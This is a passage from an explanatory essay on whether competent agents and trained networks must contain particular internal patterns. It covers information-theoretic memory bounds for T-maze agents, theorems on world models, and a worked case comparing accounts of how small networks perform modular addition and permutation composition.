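An agent can also store information in marks that it leaves behind. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) proves that observations carrying information about the past reduce the information an agent needs to represent its history. In its experiments, agents that could see a path through their environment came to use it as memory without being designed to. A revised claim about the T-maze therefore has to exclude visible traces as well as wide corridors. Showing that the agent must then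 store information about the light internally would require a proof.

### When the search finds nothing

Carvalho and Nolfi also narrowed the corridors to 29 centimetres, for robots 17 centimetres wide. This prevented the robots from storing the route in their position, but few of them used internal memory instead. In most repetitions, the best robot of each design reached only one of the four destinations. Two robots with connected memory units reached three.

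Networks of this kind can probably solve the narrow maze, but evolution failed to find a solution. Pezzulo and Nolfi describe one that needs only two internal states, one for the lights and one for whether the robot has passed the first junction. A search for a competent model that lacks the pattern can also fail even though such a model exists.

How much a failure shows depends on how likely the search was to succeed if an exception existed. Let s be this probability, and suppose that an exception is initially as likely as not. After a failed search, the probability that one exists is

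(1 − s) / (2 − s).

This is 17% if s is 0.8 but 44% if s is 0.2. Repeating the same search may not help much, because every attempt may fail for the same reason.

To estimate s, the researcher can run the search on a task where an exception is known to exist, such as a T-maze with a wide corridor. If penalising hidden units that store the light doesn't produce agents that follow a wall there, failing to find an exception in a narrow corridor is weak evidence that none exists. Success in the wide corridor gives only a rough estimate of s, since exceptions in the narrow one may be harder to find.

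Building an exception is sometimes easier than searching for one. A researcher who can describe a different solution can set the weights by hand, as Sun and Toneva did with their counting networks, and check whether the resulting model is competent.

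## Proving that the task requires the pattern

Even a thorough search can miss a competent model that lacks the pattern, but a proof can rule one out. Unlike a proof about one trained network, a theorem about every policy above some level of competence covers architectures that nobody has built and solutions that training never reaches. But such a theorem needs exact assumptions, and the pattern it proves necessary is usually more abstract than a circuit or a hidden unit.

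### How much a T-maze agent has to remember

Suppose that left and right lights are equally likely and that the agent always turns one way or the other. Let C be the light, A the turn, and S everything at the junction that differs between episodes and can affect the turn. S includes the hidden values and the agent's position, as well as any changed connection weights or marks in the maze. If the agent turns correctly with probability p, then

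I(C; S) ≥ 1 − h(p).

Here I(C; S) is the mutual information, the number of bits that S provides about the light. The binary entropy h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event with probability p. The proof has four steps:

1. The light can affect the turn only through S, so the turn provides no more information about the light than S does: I(C; S) ≥ I(C; A).
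2. By definition, I(C; A) = H(C) − H(C | A), where H is uncertainty in bits. The two lights are equally likely, so H(C) = 1.
3. Let E record whether the turn was correct. For someone who already knows the turn, learning E is the same as learning the light, so H(C | A) = H(E | A).
4. Knowing the turn can't increase the average uncertainty about E, so H(E | A) ≤ H(E) = h(p).

| Correct turns | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% | 100% |
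|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits needed about the light | 0 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 1 |

The lower bound of 0.53 bits can't be raised, because an agent that remembers the light wrongly in 10% of episodes, and always turns as it remembers, has only 0.53 bits of information about the light and still turns correctly 90% of the time. The same bound applies at every square of the corridor, because the squares look the same whichever light was shown, so the agent can't recover information it has lost.

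The assumption about the lights matters. If the light is on the left in 90% of episodes, an agent that always turns left is correct 90% of the time without remembering anything.

The bound applies to the hidden values and the position together, so it doesn't determine how the agent divides the information between them. In a wide corridor, the position can carry all of the information. The memoryless robot that Carvalho and Nolfi evolved for a maze with four destinations reached the correct one in 71.7% of trials. If the destinations were equally likely, the four-way version of the same argument shows that the robot's position and orientation carried at least 0.69 bits about the route.

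In a narrow corridor, with fixed weights and no marks, the hidden values have to hold the information, but they can hold it in different forms. Suppose unit 7 is high or low at random, and unit 12 matches it after a left light and differs from it after a right light. Together the two units identify the light perfectly, but neither gives any information alone. A swap test on either unit would reverse the turn only about half the time. This agent satisfies the bound but is a counterexample to the claim that a single unit stores the light.

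### Histories that a memory may not merge

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a similar result for a much wider range of tasks. The agent bets on whether some event will follow a given series of actions. Consider two histories that end in the same observation but call for opposite bets, because the event has a probability of at least 1/2 + γ after one and at most 1/2 − γ after the other. An agent whose memory is the same after both histories has to bet the same way, so it will do badly after at least one of them. If this happens in a share q of the test cases, the agent's average regret, meaning its shortfall relative to the best possible success rate, is at least

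q · 2γ / (1 + 2γ).

In the T-maze, the right turn is certain to succeed after one light and certain to fail after the other, so γ approaches 1/2. An agent that always merges the two lights has q = 1 and a regret of at least 1/2, so it turns correctly no more than half the time.

The theorem identifies distinctions that a memory must preserve, but a memory that stored the entire history would preserve them all. Nayebi also shows what he calls "informational modularity": if the tests fall into separate groups, a competent agent has to preserve the relevant distinctions within each group. A memory that stores everything does this without any modules, so the result doesn't support Nayebi's broader suggestion that modular specialisation is an inevitable consequence of competence.

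### Agents that adapt to known changes

Other theorems concern an agent's knowledge of its environment. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes a single decision and must still decide well when the environment changes. Its example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't experiment to learn its effects.

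Richens and Everitt describe the environment as a causal Bayesian network, which specifies which variables influence which others and with what probabilities. A change to the environment can fix a variable at some value, transform its values, or choose at random between several such interventions. They prove that if an agent decides optimally after every such change, its decisions determine the entire network of variables that influence its reward. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, a researcher can still recover an approximate network, though weak causal links may be missing. When the agent's shortfall from optimal, called regret, is small, the error in the recovered network grows in proportion to it.

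The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent must bet, without seeing any symptoms, on whether a patient has a disease. A researcher wants to know θ, the probability of disease after a treatment. The researcher tells the agent that the patient received the treatment with probability q and is otherwise certain to be healthy. The probability of disease is then qθ, so an optimal agent bets on disease once q exceeds 1/(2θ). If the agent switches at q = 0.625, θ must be 0.8. If θ is below one half, the researcher has to make the patient otherwise certain to have the disease. Finding the probability of disease without the treatment in the same way shows whether the treatment affects the disease.

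The theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't influence the environment. This fits classification but excludes most reinforcement learning, including the T-maze. Richens and Everitt expect the proof can be extended. The theorem also holds only for "almost all" environments, because in some finely tuned ones a variable has no effect on the agent's decisions. For example, a variable might affect how widely an outcome varies but never its average. The most demanding assumption is that the agent copes with every change to every variable. An agent that copes with fewer changes probably has some causal knowledge, but the theorem doesn't determine how much.

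### Agents that can pursue many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment fixed and vary the goals. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent always observes the current state, that every state can be reached from every other, and that the transition probabilities never change. A goal is either a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals.

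Suppose that, for every goal of depth up to n, a deterministic agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Let P be the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A researcher can then calculate an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices alone, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.7 and n is 101, the estimate is within 0.065 for an optimal agent and within 0.092 for one that succeeds half as often.

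To estimate P, the probability that action a in state s leads to s′, the researcher gives the agent a choice between two goals. Both require it to return to s and take action a 100 times. The first goal requires that at most r of these attempts lead to s′, and the second requires that more than r do. The agent's first action commits it to one of the goals. If P is 0.7, an optimal agent chooses the second goal when r is small and switches to the first when r is about 70. Dividing the value of r at the switch by 100 gives approximately P. The researcher can repeat the procedure for every transition.

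Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can pursue next-step goals optimally without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities, so the result requires long-term goals. The T-maze agents don't meet its conditions, since they have a single goal, don't observe the whole state, and can't return to the start after turning.

In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them. A simplified version of the algorithm still recovered the transition probabilities with low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents mastered deeper goals.

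### What the 2026 extensions change

Nayebi replaces the requirement on every goal with one on average regret, and also allows agents that choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) allows random choices too, but requires δ to be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two goals succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent, and we can learn nothing from its choices. Cifuentes also shows that choices between just two sequences are enough. For deterministic agents, these simpler goals make the error shrink faster, in proportion to log n / n.

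Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that observe only part of the state, and the result holds even if all states look identical. This is possible because the goals refer to the true states, which the agent doesn't need to recognise. If it moves at random, it will eventually visit s and take action a as often as necessary. Its knowledge of P matters only for the first choice, and it can achieve the goal without ever finding out that it has. Cifuentes points out that the result fails if goals refer to observations instead, and might fail if agents were penalised for being slow.

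Nayebi's bets do refer to observations, but Nayebi proves that even optimal yes-or-no bets don't generally determine the probabilities of future observations. An agent that bets on rain might assign it a probability of 60% or 90%. Researchers can recover the figure by having the agent choose between the bet and lotteries with known odds. Two agents can therefore be equally competent in the same environment while their choices reveal different amounts about it, depending on the goals that define competence.

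### Recoverable from behaviour or represented inside

These theorems show that a researcher can calculate a model of the environment from an agent's choices, which is different from showing that the agent's network represents such a model. Richens and colleagues argue that the network's activations must encode the model because the policy is a function of those activations. But they acknowledge that their theorem doesn't show how the agent uses the model, for instance whether it plans.

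This is true only in a weak sense. An agent could be an enormous table listing the right action for every goal and every history. A researcher could find the value of r at which the entries switch and conclude that P is 0.7. No entry contains that number, and the agent never calculates it. The researcher calculates it by comparing many entries, but the agent uses only a few of them in any one episode. Such a table would be impossibly large in practice, because the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. That is a good reason to expect real agents to have something more compact, but it isn't part of the theorem.

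*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) illustrates how little a model of this kind may contain. For agents with a single reward function, it proves that an optimal policy provides exactly n log₂ m bits about an environment with n states and m actions, if all environments are equally likely beforehand. With 10 states and 4 actions, this is 20 bits, whereas a full description of the environment requires 360 independent probabilities. Writing down one of four actions for each of ten states also takes 20 bits, so a plain list of actions contains all the information that the theorem requires. The paper makes no claim about the form of any internal model.

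Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, set a stricter standard. A network contains a world model if a simple function, such as a linear one, converts its activations into a simplified description of the world. The model counts as learned only if no equally simple function computes it from the input. A program that predicts tic-tac-toe positions perfectly from a lookup table need not meet this standard. The definition covers only the current state of the world, whereas Richens and colleagues recover the effects of actions, so a network could satisfy either criterion without the other.

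To show that an agent represents transition probabilities, a researcher would have to find activations that encode them, change those activations, and check that the agent acts as if the world had changed. Richens and colleagues warn that this kind of test risks circular reasoning, because an agent that adapts consistently to such changes must already have a causal model. The warning applies only if the researcher assumes that the agent adapts consistently instead of measuring whether it does.

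### Models that an observer supplies

Before these theorems, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby argued in 1970 that anything that regulates a system well has to be a model of it. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the 1970 proof covered only regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. They prove a more general version, in which an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently. This version applies widely because it puts few limits on what counts as having beliefs. The beliefs depend on choices the observer makes, and they may be trivial. For example, an agent's position can count as part of its environment, so a T-maze agent that follows a wall may need no informative beliefs.

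Researchers also have to specify what a model represents. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with one hidden bit and two actions. The first action resets the bit at random, and the second leaves it unchanged. After either action, the agent gets a noisy reading of the bit. A complete model of this environment needs infinitely many states, because an agent could take the second action any number of times and refine its estimate with each reading. But an agent with three memory states, which always resets the bit after one or two such readings, encounters only finitely many possible estimates, so a finite model can describe all its interactions with the environment. If researchers found that finite model inside the agent, they could mistake it for a model of the environment in general.

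### Tasks with only one optimal behaviour

A different kind of theorem applies if a task has a single optimal behaviour. Competent agents then have to converge on it, whatever their architecture. Predicting the tosses of a biased coin is an example. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the best probability for heads after k heads in n tosses is (k + 1)/(n + 2). When log loss measures the error, a predictor's average excess loss equals the average divergence of its predictions from the best ones:

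L(π) − L(π*) = E[KL(π* ‖ π)].

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero only when two probability distributions are identical. Any predictor with an excess loss below ε must therefore be within an average KL divergence of ε from the best predictions.

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested whether trained networks behave optimally and whether their internal workings resemble those of the best predictor. They used ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payoffs. They trained ten recurrent networks on each task, with new coins or machines in every episode. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal agents. On the bandit tasks, they compared rewards instead of actions, because these tasks have several optimal policies, since it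 doesn't matter which of two unfamiliar machines the agent tries first.

To compare the recurrent networks' internal states with those of the optimal agent, Mikulik and colleagues adapted the concept of simulation from computer science. One machine simulates another if a fixed rule translates each state of the second into a state of the first that produces the same outputs and leads to corresponding states. They trained a small neural network to find an approximate translation in each direction. Translating the recurrent networks' states into the optimal agent's worked well, but in the opposite direction the outputs often differed.

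They suspect that the recurrent networks remember more than they need. The optimal coin predictor is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, because only the counts matter. A recurrent network may be in different states after the two sequences, and then no translation from the predictor's state can recover the network's. The same problem limits another of Nayebi's theorems, that the memories of two competent agents must match up to relabelling. The theorem requires both memories to be minimal, with no distinctions beyond those needed for the tests, and ordinary training provides no explicit incentive for that.

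Mikulik and colleagues repeated the comparison with untrained networks, whose outputs didn't resemble the optimal agent's. But the measure of state similarity often failed to distinguish untrained networks from trained ones, probably because a large random network is in a different state after every history and so retains the whole input, from which a flexible translation can compute the counts. The evidence for a shared internal structure therefore depends on the outputs as well as the states. It also comes from a single type of recurrent network, while the argument about the best predictions applies to any predictor.

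### When training favours one solution

Some theorems show that a pattern is necessary only for networks trained in a certain way. A classifier gives each possible answer a score. Its margin is the gap between the correct answer's score and the highest wrong one, measured on the input where this gap is smallest. Larger weights can widen the gap without changing any answer, so margins can be compared fairly only between networks whose weights have the same overall size. If training includes a penalty on the weights, the networks with the lowest penalised loss approach the largest possible margin as the penalty shrinks towards zero.

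Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) used this fact in *Feature emergence via margin maximization* to predict what networks learn on algebraic tasks such as modular addition. They studied networks with one sufficiently wide hidden layer whose units square their input. They proved that in every solution with the largest margin, each active unit responds to the numbers as a wave with a single frequency, and every available frequency occurs somewhere in the network.

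Correct addition doesn't require waves, since a network that had memorised the whole addition table would also answer every question correctly, though with a smaller margin. The theorem explains why training might produce waves rather than memorisation, but a different penalty, activation function or number of layers could lead to something else. Morwani and colleagues didn't measure the size of the weights by the usual sum of squares, so their theorem doesn't exactly cover even the ordinary penalty. Real training may also stop early or settle on a solution that isn't the best one.

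The task requires the pattern if E(π) holds for every π in Π with L(π) < ε. Training requires it if E(π) holds for every such π that also minimises some further quantity, such as the size of the weights. In Qian and Pehlevan's linear networks, a theorem about the smallest weights would correctly predict persistent memory when training penalises weights, but it would be wrong when training penalises activity, because that penalty favours chains that perform the task just as well.

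Such a theorem is still useful to someone who plans to retrain a model with a new seed and the same procedure, but it guarantees nothing if they change the optimiser or the penalty.

### Checking whether real models meet the assumptions

A theorem applies to a trained model only if the model and its environment satisfy the assumptions. Researchers can test some of these directly.

| Assumption | How to check it |
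|---|---|
| The junction reveals nothing about the light. | Train a classifier to predict the light from the junction observation. It should be right half the time. |
| Only the hidden values store the light. | Give all hidden values at the junction the same fixed settings in every episode. Correct turns should fall to 50%. |
| Every state is reachable from every other. | Look for actions that the agent can't undo, such as deleting a file. |
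| The agent knows what has changed. | State the change explicitly, and check that the agent's decisions depend on it. |

Competence is harder to establish. For the T-maze, a researcher can calculate a lower confidence limit for p. If an agent turns correctly in all of 100 independent episodes, p is at least 97% with 95% confidence, which requires at least 0.81 bits of information about the light. For the theorem about many goals, no practical sample can show that an agent is competent at every goal, since one untested goal could be the exception. But a sample can estimate average regret, as Nayebi's version requires.

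Regret also depends on how well the best possible agent would do, which researchers often don't know. A success rate of 95% proves that regret is at most 5%, because no agent can exceed 100%. But this reasoning doesn't help with the goals that matter most in the proof. Near the switching point, both options succeed about half the time, so even a perfect agent would succeed only about half the time.

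Researchers should then put the measured values into the bound, because a valid theorem can still give a bound too loose to be informative. With an average regret of 0.04 and 50 attempts per goal, Nayebi's general bound allows an average error of about 0.28 in the recovered probabilities, plus a further term of order 1/n. In an environment with 20 states, guessing 1/20 for every transition would give an average error of at most 0.095. With a regret of 0.01 and 10,000 attempts, the bound falls to about 0.03 and becomes informative.

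Researchers who know an environment's true transition probabilities can also test the theorem's conclusion directly. They can apply the recovery algorithm to the agent and compare the result with those probabilities, as Richens and colleagues did with agents that violated their assumptions. An accurate result shows that the model can be recovered from this agent, whether or not the theorem applies. If an error exceeds the theorem's bound, at least one assumption must be false.

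## Worked case: small networks that add and multiply in groups

Several teams have trained small networks on the same mathematical tasks and published different accounts of how the networks solve them. Each task has a finite number of inputs, so researchers can test a network on all of them. Training takes so little computing that they can also train hundreds of networks and look for exceptions.

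### Adding on a clock and rearranging lists

One task is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 modulo 12. The network receives two numbers a and b and must output their sum modulo n. If n is 113, there are 113² = 12,769 possible pairs.

In the other task, the network has to combine two permutations, which are rearrangements of a list. The order in which they are applied matters. Suppose one permutation swaps the first and third items and another reverses the list. Starting from 1 2 3 4, the swap gives 3 2 1 4, and reversing that gives 4 1 2 3. Reversing first gives 4 3 2 1, and the swap then gives 2 3 4 1. The 120 permutations of five items, which mathematicians call S₅, form 14,400 ordered pairs.

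Both tasks involve combining two elements of a group. A group is a set with an associative rule for combining any two elements to get an element of the set, an identity element that changes nothing, and an inverse that undoes each element. An account of how networks add might therefore extend to how they combine permutations.

### Adding by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs modulo 113. It soon memorised those pairs, but it answered the others correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the data. This late improvement is known as grokking. They concluded that the trained network adds as follows:

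1. It represents each number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. This places the numbers on a circle, and the frequency k determines their order around it.
2. It combines the two numbers using identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. It scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.
4. It adds up the scores for several frequencies.

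Step 4 is needed because, with a single frequency, the best wrong answers score 0.998 and the correct answer scores 1. The highest-scoring wrong answers differ between frequencies, so the correct answer stands out in the total. This network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

A weighted sum of the five waves explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores. In 433 of the 512 hidden units, a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%.

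This is strong evidence about one network. Nanda and colleagues report broadly consistent results for other depths, primes and amounts of training data, but all these networks were small transformers. Other designs are worth testing because step 2 involves multiplication, which attention makes easy and other components may not.

### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, ran such a test with addition modulo 59. They varied how much of the attention was learned rather than fixed and uniform. They called Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the clock, and found that networks with mostly fixed attention tended to use a different one, which they called the pizza.

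The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. On an ordinary clock face with a radius of 1, these pairs all add up to 4:

| Pair | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 2 o'clock | 0.87 |
| 12 and 4 | 2 o'clock | 0.50 |
| 11 and 5 | None | 0 |
| 10 and 6 | 8 o'clock | 0.50 |

All four midpoints lie on the line between 2 and 8 o'clock. Pairs with a different sum lie on a different line, so the network can find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on. This requires absolute values rather than multiplication. Hidden units with the ReLU function, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, can easily compute absolute values. The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other, because every such midpoint is at the centre. The scores of the two algorithms are:

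Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

In a network with fixed attention, Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the resulting scores and the clock formula 75%. The network's accuracy rose from 32.8% with one circle to 91.4% with three, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. A network with ordinary attention was 100% accurate with three circles.

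Wider networks switched from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm at a higher level of learned attention. The claim that networks add by the clock algorithm therefore needs to be limited to certain combinations of attention and width.

In a less noticed result, Zhong and colleagues found that only 34% of one-layer networks with perfect validation accuracy had circular embeddings by their measure. Among networks with two to four layers, the share was 6% to 12%. Yet *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circular structure a "robust empirical regularity" and cites Zhong and colleagues among its evidence. The conflict between the papers may be smaller than it seems, because the measure counts a network as circular only if each of the four main directions in its embeddings closely follows a single wave. A network that mixes two frequencies in one direction would fail, but someone would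 have to examine the excluded networks to find out how many do this.

### Multiplying matrices

Chughtai and colleagues looked for an algorithm that would work for any finite group. Their account uses representations. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each element of a group so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements:

ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).

The sign representation of S₅ assigns 1 to permutations that take an even number of swaps and −1 to those that take an odd number, so it can only narrow the answer to 60 of the 120 permutations. The standard representation assigns a different 4-by-4 matrix to each permutation, so it can identify the answer by itself. Both are irreducible, meaning they can't be split into smaller representations.

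According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and scores each answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹). The trace is largest when c = ab. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the clock is a special case of this algorithm.

They gave four lines of evidence from one network with 128 hidden units, trained on S₅:

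1. The traces for the sign and standard representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the output scores. Using only this part of the scores reduced the test loss by 70%.
2. The same two representations accounted for almost all of the variance in the input weights and 94% in the output weights. The input weights used only 17 independent directions out of a possible 120.
3. The hidden units fell into separate groups: 119 carried the standard representation, 7 carried the sign, and 2 were always off. The matrices ρ(ab) could be recovered almost exactly from the units' values, although they explained only 11.3% of the variance in the standard group.
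4. Removing the standard ρ(ab) from the hidden values raised the loss from 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Removing the parts that the algorithm doesn't use made no difference.

Chughtai and colleagues then trained 50 networks on S₅ with different seeds. Most learned the sign and standard representations, but some learned others, and the number of representations learned varied between networks. Because of this variation, they found only weak universality. None of the networks learned the six-dimensional representation, so the 95% upper bound on its frequency is 5.8%.

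To test whether the algorithm is universal, they trained transformers and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which have no attention, on seven groups, with four seeds for each combination of architecture and group. Even if all four runs of a combination agree, the upper bound on its exception rate is still 53%, and the published averages could hide an exception. In transformers trained on addition modulo 118, keeping only the terms that the algorithm uses raised the average loss from 0.0000002 to 0.26, so these networks evidently relied on something else as well.

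### Sorting permutations into cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the same set-up for permutations of five and six items and proposed a different algorithm. It relies on subgroups, which are smaller groups within a group. For example, the 24 permutations of five items that leave item 5 in place form a subgroup. Its cosets are the five equal-sized sets we get by sorting all 120 permutations by where they move item 5.

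One of their hidden units helps to determine whether the combined permutation moves item 1 to position 5. The first permutation moves item 1 to some position m, and the second moves whatever is in some position m′ to position 5. Item 1 therefore ends up in position 5 exactly when m = m′. The unit adds one number for m and another for m′:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
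| Number added if this is m | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Number added if this is m′ | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

If m and m′ are both 2, the sum is 2 − 2 = 0. If m is 2 and m′ is 4, the sum is 2 + 2 = 4. A positive sum activates the unit, which then lowers the scores of the 24 permutations that move item 1 to position 5. Another unit with the signs reversed does the same for negative sums. Together, the units for all 25 combinations of item and position identify the permutation.

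Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆. For each unit, they searched for the subgroup H whose cosets best described its values f, using the measure

C_H(f) = Σ Var(f within a coset) / Var(f),

where the sum is over the cosets of H. S₅ has 156 subgroups and S₆ has 1,455, so a search might find good matches by chance. But a unit with random values would score about 2 or more for any proper subgroup with more than one element, since the formula adds the variances of the cosets instead of averaging them. Over 99.2% of the units scored below 1, and most scored below 0.000001. When the researchers removed the units that scored 1 or more from the S₅ networks, 126 of the 128 were as accurate as before, and the other two fell to 99% and 98%.

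They also tested specific predictions of their account by changing the networks. Reversing the sign of one permutation's contribution reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing both signs left it at 100%. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value reduced the average loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. The lower loss fits the coset account, because the absolute value is zero only when m = m′, whereas ReLU is also zero for negative sums.

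Stander and colleagues found no evidence of matrix multiplication except for the one-dimensional sign representation. They also argued that most of the evidence for the matrix account fits cosets equally well. For the standard representation, the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹) equals the number of items that ab and c move to the same position, minus one. A network that counts these shared positions will produce output scores that match the traces without multiplying any matrices, so the match doesn't show which method the network uses.

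### Corners of a tetrahedron

*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) identifies structure that both teams had missed. It is easiest to picture for permutations of four items. If the corners of a tetrahedron are labelled 1 to 4, each of the 24 permutations corresponds to a rotation or reflection that rearranges the corners. The matrices of these movements form a representation, and sorting the permutations by where they move a given corner produces cosets. For five items, the corresponding shape has five evenly spaced corners in four dimensions. Wu and colleagues use the term ρ-set for a set of points that a representation rearranges in this way.

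In their account, each hidden unit belongs to a pair of corners, b and b′. For inputs x and y, its value is

ReLU(bᵀρ(x)v − vᵀρ(y)b′),

where v is a direction shared by all the units in the circuit. It contributes to the score of each answer z in proportion to −bᵀρ(z)b′. The numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 in the coset example can be read as the positions of the five corners along v.

This explains part of the variation between seeds. S₅ has two four-dimensional representations, and Chughtai and colleagues could not explain why networks learned the standard one much more often. Wu and colleagues point out that the standard representation's smallest ρ-set has 5 points, so a complete circuit needs 5² = 25 units. The other representation's smallest ρ-set has 10 points, so its circuit needs 100. Across all the representations of S₅, the smaller a representation's smallest ρ-set, the more often networks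 learned it.

### How a proof tests an explanation

Wu and colleagues tested the accounts with compact proofs, a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). That paper used it on small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. The method turns an explanation of a network into a guaranteed minimum accuracy:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
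2. For each pair of inputs, calculate a lower bound on the correct answer's lead in the idealised network.
3. Calculate the most that the differences between the idealised and the real network could reduce this lead.
4. Count the pairs for which the lead is larger than the possible reduction. The real network must answer all of these correctly.

If the correct answer leads by 10 and the differences could reduce that lead by at most 6, the real network is certain to be right. If they could reduce it by 12, the pair doesn't count, although the network may still answer it correctly. The bound therefore remains true even when a bad explanation makes it low.

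A researcher could get a perfect bound without any explanation by running the network on all 14,400 pairs, so the proof also has to be faster than that. The ρ-set account allows a faster proof because every pair of inputs gives the correct answer the same lead in the idealised network, so checking one pair is enough. Wu and colleagues' program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every pair. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a test of both accuracy and simplicity. Simplicity matters because an "explanation" that copied all the weights would match the network perfectly but save no time.

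Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅, all with essentially perfect accuracy. The ρ-set account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them. The coset account gave a bound of 0% for every network, because it leaves many details of the weights open and the proof must allow for their worst-case values. The matrix account gave no useful bound either, since it doesn't specify how the ReLU units multiply.

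### The networks without a good bound

Fifty-five networks had bounds below 95%, most of them close to 0%. Wu and colleagues inspected these networks and found departures from their account in 45. In some, the direction v differed between units that should have shared it. These networks had higher losses and larger weights, which suggests that training had stopped at a poorer solution. In others, the units for some pairs of corners were missing. The average bounds imply that all 45 had bounds near zero.

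The 45 networks do the task well without complete ρ-set circuits, so neither the task nor the training procedure requires them. About ten other networks have a weak bound but no known departure from the ρ-set account. They may differ from it in a way nobody has noticed, or they may follow it with small errors that the proof treats too pessimistically. Wu and colleagues say that a weak bound is not strong evidence against an explanation. This also applies to the coset account. The proofs show that it is incomplete, but they don't show that it is wrong, since in all 100 networks the units did concentrate on cosets and on single representations.

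Stander and colleagues' interventions have the opposite limitation, since passing them, like passing the swap test, only weakly supports an account. When Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be true, they got results in the same direction.

The proof verified the network in 45 of 100 training runs, which gives a 95% interval of about 35% to 55% for the share of networks from this training procedure that it can verify. The account could fit a larger share.

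### Remainders that are only roughly equal

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one algorithm. The algorithm is based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, because 91 = 7 × 13, we can identify any whole number from 0 to 90 from its remainders when divided by 7 and by 13. If the first remainder is 3, the number must be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If the second is 10, it must be 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists.

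A hidden unit that computes a wave can pick out such a list. Modulo 66, a wave with frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, because cos(2π · 11a/66) = cos(2πa/6). It has the same value at all multiples of 6, which form a coset. Since 67 is prime, numbers modulo 67 have no cosets of this kind. But cos(2π · 11a/67) is 1 at 0, 0.996 at 6 and 0.982 at 12, while at 3 it is −0.999. The unit therefore responds almost equally to 0, 6 and 12, which belong to what McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. Each frequency groups the numbers differently, and adding the scores works like finding the number that is on every list.

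They also calculated how many frequencies are enough. Suppose a network uses m randomly chosen frequencies, so that the correct answer scores m. With probability at least ρ (here just a number), the correct answer leads every other answer by more than δm if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For a lead of 10% with 90% probability, this gives 5 frequencies for n = 59 and only 8 for n = 3,481. In trained clocks, pizzas and MLPs, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of n. McCracken and colleagues also replaced the first-layer units with simple waves in networks with one to four layers and many settings, and in most cases accuracy didn't fall.

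### A discovery or a looser description?

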